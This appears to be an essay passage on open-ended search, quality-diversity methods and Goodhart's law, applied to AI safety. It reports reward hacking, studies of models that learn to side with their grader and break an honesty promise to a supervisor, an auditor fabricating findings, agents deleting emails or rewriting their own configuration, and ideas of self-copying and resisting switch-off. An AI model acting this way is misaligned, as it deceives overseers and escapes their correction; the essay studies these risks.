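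Some evidence supports him on the posing of questions. In *Advice for young researchers*, Togelius (2026), who works on AI for games, creativity and open-endedness, finds that an agent can now take a research idea, or come up with one, and return a finished paper. He calls the typical result "fairly solid but also quite boring", with incremental progress on a minor problem. This is one researcher's impression, and he expects agents to be much better at designing and carrying out research within a year. In *An Anthropic mathematician claims to have proven the Riemann hypothesis*, Yates (2026) concludes from the large number of new results that mathematicians now need to rethink how they judge which questions and answers matter.

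### Keeping the goal and the detours

A search can partly follow an objective and partly ignore it. A commenter on *[Book Review] Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* suggests that a robot could use A*, a standard route-finding algorithm. A* keeps a list of every option it has found but not yet tried, and continues from the one with the lowest sum of distance travelled so far and estimated distance left.

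Even a cruder version, which uses only the estimate, solves the corridor example from the start of the argument. It follows the corridor to 12 and then 5, hits the wall, goes back to the 38 it had set aside, and continues through 45 and 20 to the goal. The objective is as deceptive as before, but the search succeeds because it kept a record of the option it passed over.

The drawback is that this search won't move to the point at 45 until it has tried everything within its reach that scores better. There are only two such positions in the corridor, but a space of pictures or programs could contain more than anyone will ever be able to test.

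Quality-diversity search deals with this by comparing candidates only with others of their own kind. Stanley and his collaborators helped develop the method, so it is more an outgrowth of their argument than a rebuttal. In an example from Lila Sciences, an ordinary search for the best restaurant in San Francisco returns the highest-rated one, whereas a quality-diversity search returns the highest-rated one at each price in each neighbourhood.

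The best-known version, MAP-Elites, divides the possible behaviours into a grid of cells and keeps one candidate per cell. A newcomer gets in if its cell is empty or if it beats the current occupant. *GAE* (2026) gives the usual measure of success, which adds up the scores f of the occupants of all the filled cells c in the archive A:

QD(A) = Σ f(A[c])

If three cells hold candidates that score 9, 4 and 2, the total is 15. A newcomer that scores 3 in an empty cell raises the total to 18, though a search for a single winner would have discarded it. A newcomer that scores 8 in the cell that holds the 9 is rejected. In the corridor example, the point at 45 would survive because nothing else is in its cell.

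The Darwin Gödel Machine tests part of this idea on AI agents. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, started with a simple coding agent, built on a language model, that could edit its own code. Each round went as follows:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of all earlier working agents. High scorers are more likely to be picked, as are agents with few offspring, but every agent has some chance.
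2. The parent reads the logs of its own test results, proposes an improvement and writes it into its own code.
3. The system tests the new agent on coding tasks, and archives it if it runs and can still edit code.

After 80 rounds, the best agent's score on SWE-bench, a set of real software-repair tasks, had risen from 20% to 50%. A variant that kept no archive and always modified its latest working version did worse on both coding benchmarks tested. Two of the best agent's ancestors, from rounds 4 and 56, scored below their parents, so a search that accepted only improvements would have dropped them.

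This is weaker evidence for stepping stones than it seems. The version without an archive built on its latest agent rather than its best one, so a single bad change could hold it back for a long time. The comparison therefore shows that keeping earlier agents helps, but it is weaker evidence that keeping a variety of them helps. The two dips may also be partly noise, since Zhang and colleagues note that the scores vary from run to run.

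A follow-up system can also rewrite its own procedure for improving itself. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran it five times with an archive and five times without one, on two tasks. The tasks were to predict whether a conference had accepted a paper and to write reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot. The table gives median scores, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

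| Task | Starting agent | With archive | Without archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting paper acceptance | 0.0 | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) |
| Writing robot rewards | 0.060 | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |

The archive clearly helped, though the wide intervals in the last column suggest that some runs did fairly well without it. The zeros also exaggerate the gap on the first task, since the starting agent failed only because its answers were in the wrong format.

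The robot task's final test was to get the robot's body as high as possible. Standing tall was a local optimum, because it scored well but jumping scored better. The new system nearly always found rewards that made the robot jump. The original Darwin Gödel Machine, customised by hand for the task, also had an archive but often got stuck at standing tall, so an archive doesn't guarantee an escape from deception.

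AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, applies a similar mixture to mathematics and computing. A language model rewrites programs, an automatic evaluator scores them, and the model builds on the better ones in the next round. *Toward Self-Evolving Geospatial Algorithms* (2026) credits AlphaEvolve with measurable improvements on long-standing problems, including matrix multiplication.

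AlphaEvolve has an explicit objective throughout, but it doesn't keep only the top-scoring programs. According to *ThetaEvolve* (2025), AlphaEvolve's developers mention only briefly that its store of programs draws on MAP-Elites and on "islands", which are separate populations that evolve side by side. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) explains that the islands occasionally exchange their best programs and are meant to stop the whole search from settling too early on one kind of solution.

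*RankEvolve* (2026) searches for better document-retrieval algorithms with an open-source system modelled on AlphaEvolve. The system sorts the programs in each island, or subpopulation, into a grid by their length and by how much they differ from the rest. According to the paper, it does this because a search that always builds on the best program soon stagnates.

*CodeEvolve* (2025) reports a test of this closer to Stanley's question than the one in the Darwin Gödel Machine. It compared MAP-Elites with a plain population, which a new solution could join by beating the worst current member. The plain population selects for the objective and keeps earlier solutions, but does nothing to protect variety. Only the MAP-Elites versions surpassed AlphaEvolve's results.

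This supports Stanley's diagnosis more than his remedy. Candidates with poor scores are worth keeping, but these systems still use the objective to choose the winner in each cell. David D'Ambrosio, a member of Stanley's own team, told Lila Sciences that a grounded goal helps to focus research because it exposes assumptions that hold only in toy problems. His colleague Thomas Sheppard sees "incremental or derivative creativity" in AlphaEvolve and thinks that transformative creativity probably needs another breakthrough. AlphaEvolve can work only on problems for which someone has already written an evaluator.

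## Is a deceptive objective the same problem as Goodhart's law, and what follows for AI safety?

An evaluator can also fail without any dead end, if a program finds a way to score well without doing the job the score was meant to measure. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, give the usual wording of this problem, known as Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Stanley also warns against chasing a score, but he describes a different problem, deception, in which the search can stall even when the score measures the goal exactly.

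### Four ways for a measure to fail

Charles Goodhart, an economist, was writing about monetary policy in 1975 when he observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, define a Goodhart effect as a case where optimisation breaks the statistical link between a goal and the proxy that stands in for it. They distinguish four variants:

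- Regressional: the proxy is the goal plus some noise, so choosing the highest scores also selects for lucky noise. If ability and luck contribute equally to the spread of exam scores, students who score 20 points above average are typically only about 10 points above it in ability.
- Extremal: the proxy tracks the goal in the ordinary range but not at the extremes. A wind gauge may read too low once the wind exceeds what the instrument was built for.
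- Causal: acting on the proxy changes its relation to the goal. A teacher who raises the grades in the register, for example, has not taught anyone anything.
- Adversarial: someone with other aims exploits the proxy. The standard story, which may not be true, is that the British in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras and people began breeding cobras to collect it.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang call Goodhart's law weak when pushing the measure further is merely useless for the goal, and strong when it harms the goal. They prove that the outcome depends on how often very large gaps between the measure and the goal occur.

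### The blocked sensor

The corridor robot can illustrate the difference between the two problems. Suppose it can cover its distance sensor, which then reads 0. At the start, 30 units from the goal, covering the sensor gives the robot a perfect score. The search keeps that move because no other move can score higher. Manheim and Garrabrant call this metric manipulation, because the robot changes the reading without moving.

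Now suppose the experimenter replaces the sensor with an overhead camera that the robot can't block.

| | Blocked sensor | Dead end |
|---|---|---|
| Score (lower is better) | 0 | 5 |
| Real distance to goal | 30 | 5 |
| Moves still needed | 4 | 6 |
| Score with the camera | 30 | 5 |
| What the search does next | Carries on looking | Stays stuck |

The camera fixes the first failure but not the second, because the reading of 5 was already correct. The robot that had blocked its sensor will now go down the corridor, since 12 is better than 30, and end up at the same wall.

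The dead end is also easier to notice. A robot that stops at 5 has visibly not arrived, but one that reports 0 looks successful to anyone who reads only the scores. This makes Goodhart's law the more direct worry for AI safety. A stalled search mostly wastes time and money, but people may start using a system that scores perfectly while doing something else.

Better measures sometimes work in practice. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained a language model to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour. They used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earns a high score. Their first two scoring rules failed because the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it hadn't established. They then had a judge compare two investigations of the same target, and included some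 targets with nothing to find. The new rule was more robust, and the small model they trained matched a much larger one on their overall evaluation. A comparable repair would not have freed the robot from the corridor.

### Where the two problems overlap

Whether deception counts as a Goodhart problem depends on what the score is meant to measure. The robot's sensor measures distance exactly, but it is a bad proxy for progress, meaning how few moves remain. In the corridor, positions with better scores usually have more moves left.

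If closeness to a goal is a proxy for progress, deception most resembles the extremal variant of Goodhart's law. Closeness is a good guide when a goal is one or two steps away. People learn to trust it there and then apply it to distant goals, where it no longer tracks progress. This also explains why Stanley exempts modest objectives from his argument.

A deceptive objective doesn't fit Goodhart's law perfectly, though. Manheim and Garrabrant's definition requires optimisation to break a link between proxy and goal, but the walls made distance a poor guide before the robot had moved. An accurate measure of progress would have to count the moves remaining, which takes a map of the maze, and anyone with the map wouldn't need to search. That is why Woolley and Stanley could argue that a more faithful score for image resemblance would have done worse, which would be an odd claim about an ordinary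 Goodhart problem.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, describe a related mistake. Reward functions often mix things people want for their own sake with things they want only as a means. Applied to the corridor, their point would be that the experimenter wants the robot to arrive, but the score also rewards it for being near. A score of 1 for arriving and 0 for everything else would avoid the confusion, but it would give the robot no direction until it happened to arrive.

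*Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) describes reward hacking, a Goodhart problem in which an AI system earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend. In its example, a robotic vacuum cleaner rewarded for collecting dirt punctures its own bag and collects the same dirt forever. The paper treats this as a fault in specifying the goal. It doesn't mention Goodhart's law or compare it with deception, so the parallel drawn here is an inference from the two definitions.

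### Models that side with their grader

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) studies what happens when language models are optimized against an imperfect score. It says its results are unlikely to capture adversarial failures of this kind because its models weren't powerful enough to manipulate the score deliberately, but it warns that future models could be.

By 2026, *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* had put models in four training games with built-in loopholes, including a flawed proxy and a reward the models could tamper with. The models often learned to exploit these loopholes without being told to.

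Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked at the motive behind such behaviour. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it acts on its beliefs about what its grader rewards, the grader being the automated process that scores its outputs. This is hard to detect, because a model that wants to please its grader behaves just like one that wants to help its user whenever the grader rewards helping. Højmark and colleagues therefore gave models false beliefs that set the two against each other:

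1. They generated thousands of documents, such as memos and news articles, describing a world in which the grader prefers one coding style and users prefer the opposite.
2. They trained one copy of a model on these documents, and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same tasks and measured how much the behaviour differed.

If G is the grader, D the other party and f a coding style, the gap is

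R(G prefers f, D prefers the opposite) − R(G prefers the opposite, D prefers f)

where R is how often the model uses style f. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. The swap matters because a model that knew only the grader's taste might reasonably assume that users share it. Højmark and colleagues first checked the method on models they had trained to please a known party, and it picked out the right one.

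They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model had promised its supervisor that it would be honest but could complete the task only by breaking that promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
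|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was far more sensitive to what it believed the grader wanted. Across 14 coding evaluations, the model also tended to side with the grader more as training went on, while its preferences between other parties, such as users and company leadership, changed comparatively little. This makes it less likely that later versions had simply become more responsive to documents in general. Højmark and colleagues also measured a version of gpt-oss-120b, an open model, that others had trained to cheat on tests. Its average gap in favour of the grader was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

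I would be careful about generalising from this.

The trend was stronger in some evaluations than in others, and OpenAI's released models do get safety training. In a course project, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment by comparing versions of Olmo 3, an open model, from before and after RL, but did not find the effect. RL can therefore produce reward-seeking but does not always do so.

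### Does variety protect against bad objectives?

The usual remedy for a model that has learned the wrong lesson is to train it on more varied tasks, so that the lesson no longer earns reward. Højmark and colleagues doubt that this works against reward-seeking. A model that correctly guesses what each new grader rewards will score well on every new task, so training won't penalise its reward-seeking.

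More variety might even make things worse. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies how RL can spread traits that nobody rewards, using the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, the equation is

change in a trait's average = Cov(w, z)

where z is the trait, w is how strongly training favours an output relative to the average, and Cov is their covariance, which is positive when they tend to rise together. Suppose two of four answers are flattering, and training gives those two a weight of 1.5 and the others 0.5. The covariance is 0.25, so the share of flattering answers rises from 50% to 75%, whether or not flattery was the reason for the higher weights.

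Suppose that training covers ten kinds of task. A habit that raises the score on only one kind is selected for about a tenth as strongly as it would be if every task were of that kind. Working out what the grader rewards can raise the score on all ten. Adding more kinds of task further weakens selection for the narrow habit but not for the general one.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a formal framework for measuring such pressures. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar hypothesis with a toy model in which adding enough diversity lets reward-seeking win even if it starts out very rare.

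However, trying to do what the user wants is also a strategy that works across environments. Varied environments favour general strategies over narrow ones, but they don't favour one general strategy over another that earns the same reward. Graders have to create that difference by scoring the intended behaviour higher in cases where the two strategies lead to different behaviour.

This is variety in the training tasks, whereas Stanley's argument is about variety in the candidates that a search keeps. The 2026 studies don't test novelty search or quality-diversity search, so they don't refute the case for collecting stepping stones. But the blocked sensor suggests that variety among candidates doesn't protect against cheating either. If a robot could tamper with the record of where it finished, it could report a new position every time and earn a high novelty score without moving. In a quality-diversity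 search, a candidate that cheats the evaluator can win its cell, and different ways of cheating can fill many cells. Keeping varied candidates helps a search escape dead ends, but someone still has to check that the measurements are accurate.

### Stanley's debate with Liron Shapira

Many arguments about the danger of superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people, assume that it will pursue some goal with great skill. Stanley disputed this in *Debate with a former OpenAI Research Team Lead* (2025), an episode of the podcast Doom Debates hosted by Liron Shapira. He argued that creativity is the most distinctive feature of human intelligence, so a superintelligence would have to be open-ended too. In his view, it would have interests but would not organise itself around achieving distant goals, because it would understand that this doesn't work.

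Shapira replied that the limits Stanley describes are limits of human foresight. They discussed an attempt to build a computer in 1844, a century before the first electronic ones. Shapira thought a sufficiently intelligent planner could have worked out the steps and built it. Stanley answered that a superintelligence would have better hypotheses than people but would still have to test them and discover the steps gradually. When Shapira asked whether an AI could be open-ended and also much better than humans at reaching goals, Stanley doubted it and said humans might already be near the limit.

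Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis somewhat supports Shapira's position, but a proof doesn't require laboratory experiments. Stanley's point about testing is much more plausible for physical inventions, where even an excellent theory may leave out a material property that nobody has measured.

But his conclusion about goals doesn't follow from this. Even if nobody can foresee the steps to a distant goal, an AI could keep the goal and explore widely until it found them. It could also do great harm through modest objectives, which Stanley agrees people and machines can pursue directly. Copying itself to another computer, for example, may take several steps, but they are known. And the o3 results suggest that ordinary training can already push models towards pursuing a grader's approval, whatever the best route to creativity is.

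They also disagreed about instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals would all seek the same means, such as money, computing power and not being switched off. Stanley didn't expect this of a superintelligence. He argued that taking extreme measures for one interest would make it give up too much of what it could do for its many others. This is a reasonable argument against sacrificing everything to a trip to Pluto, the example they discussed, but a weaker one against gathering resources in general, because more resources would help with all of the superintelligence's interests.

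Stanley thought superintelligence could be dangerous. He called open-endedness "a different kind of danger", and complained that people who think only about goals are preparing for the wrong danger. He declined to put a number on the risk of catastrophe but said it was above zero, and that this was a large part of why he had stopped working on machine learning at the time. He tentatively suggested studying how institutions have kept other open-ended processes, such as science, under control, and requiring a person's approval for very large decisions.

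### Controlling a search that has no goal

Ecoffet and colleagues had described much of this danger five years earlier. They distinguish what the designer of an open-ended system hopes for, what the system rewards, and the goals its agents develop. In an ordinary search, the reward is usually a direct translation of the designer's hope. In an open-ended search, it is more like the rules of an economy, a guess about which conditions will lead to good inventions.

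Ecoffet and colleagues' main example is evolution, which rewarded survival and reproduction but produced people who want food, sex, art and justice, and who use birth control. They think that much of what is valuable in human life comes from this break with evolution's incentives. But much safety research tries to prevent an AI from breaking with its designers' incentives in the same way. Ecoffet and colleagues make few confident recommendations and mostly propose experiments. One is to run MAP-Elites with a list of cells to fill and a list of forbidden cells, and see whether the search can fill the required cells without ever finding a good candidate for a forbidden one.

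*Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2025), a position paper updated for a 2026 conference, makes the concern about prediction more precise. It defines a system as open-ended if its outputs are both novel and learnable to an observer. They are novel if an observer who stops learning today will always meet later outputs that are harder to predict, and learnable if an observer who keeps watching predicts better. Learnability rules out television static, which stays unpredictable however long one watches.

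A safety test done once can therefore go out of date. Sheth and colleagues express this as a failure of certification, in which the expected harm of an output is below some threshold ε at one time and that of a later output is above it. Both estimates use what the observer knows at the start, so the formula describes a danger the observer could have foreseen. A danger that nobody could have estimated at the start is more worrying. Novelty by itself doesn't imply harm, however, since an unpredictable output may be a harmless picture.

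The recent examples from Sheth and colleagues are also less clear-cut than the theory. One agent lost its instruction to ask first when its software compressed its working memory, and it began deleting a user's emails. This was a failure of control, but the agent was pursuing an ordinary task. A case closer to the theory is an agent that scheduled a nightly job to add new instructions to its own configuration file. Its behaviour drifted, and nobody noticed for two weeks. Sheth and colleagues present these cases as early signs and acknowledge that fully open-ended systems are not yet in wide use.

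They recommend continuous monitoring, with people or other AI systems deciding which outputs the search may build on. Their definition partly supports this, because an observer who keeps watching a learnable system gets better at predicting it. They also suggest keeping exploration close to behaviours already known to be safe. This is sensible for a robot that could injure someone, but it can remove the stepping stones that make an open-ended search worth running. If the corridor robot had to stay within 40 units of its goal, it could not pass through the point at 45, which is on the only route that works.
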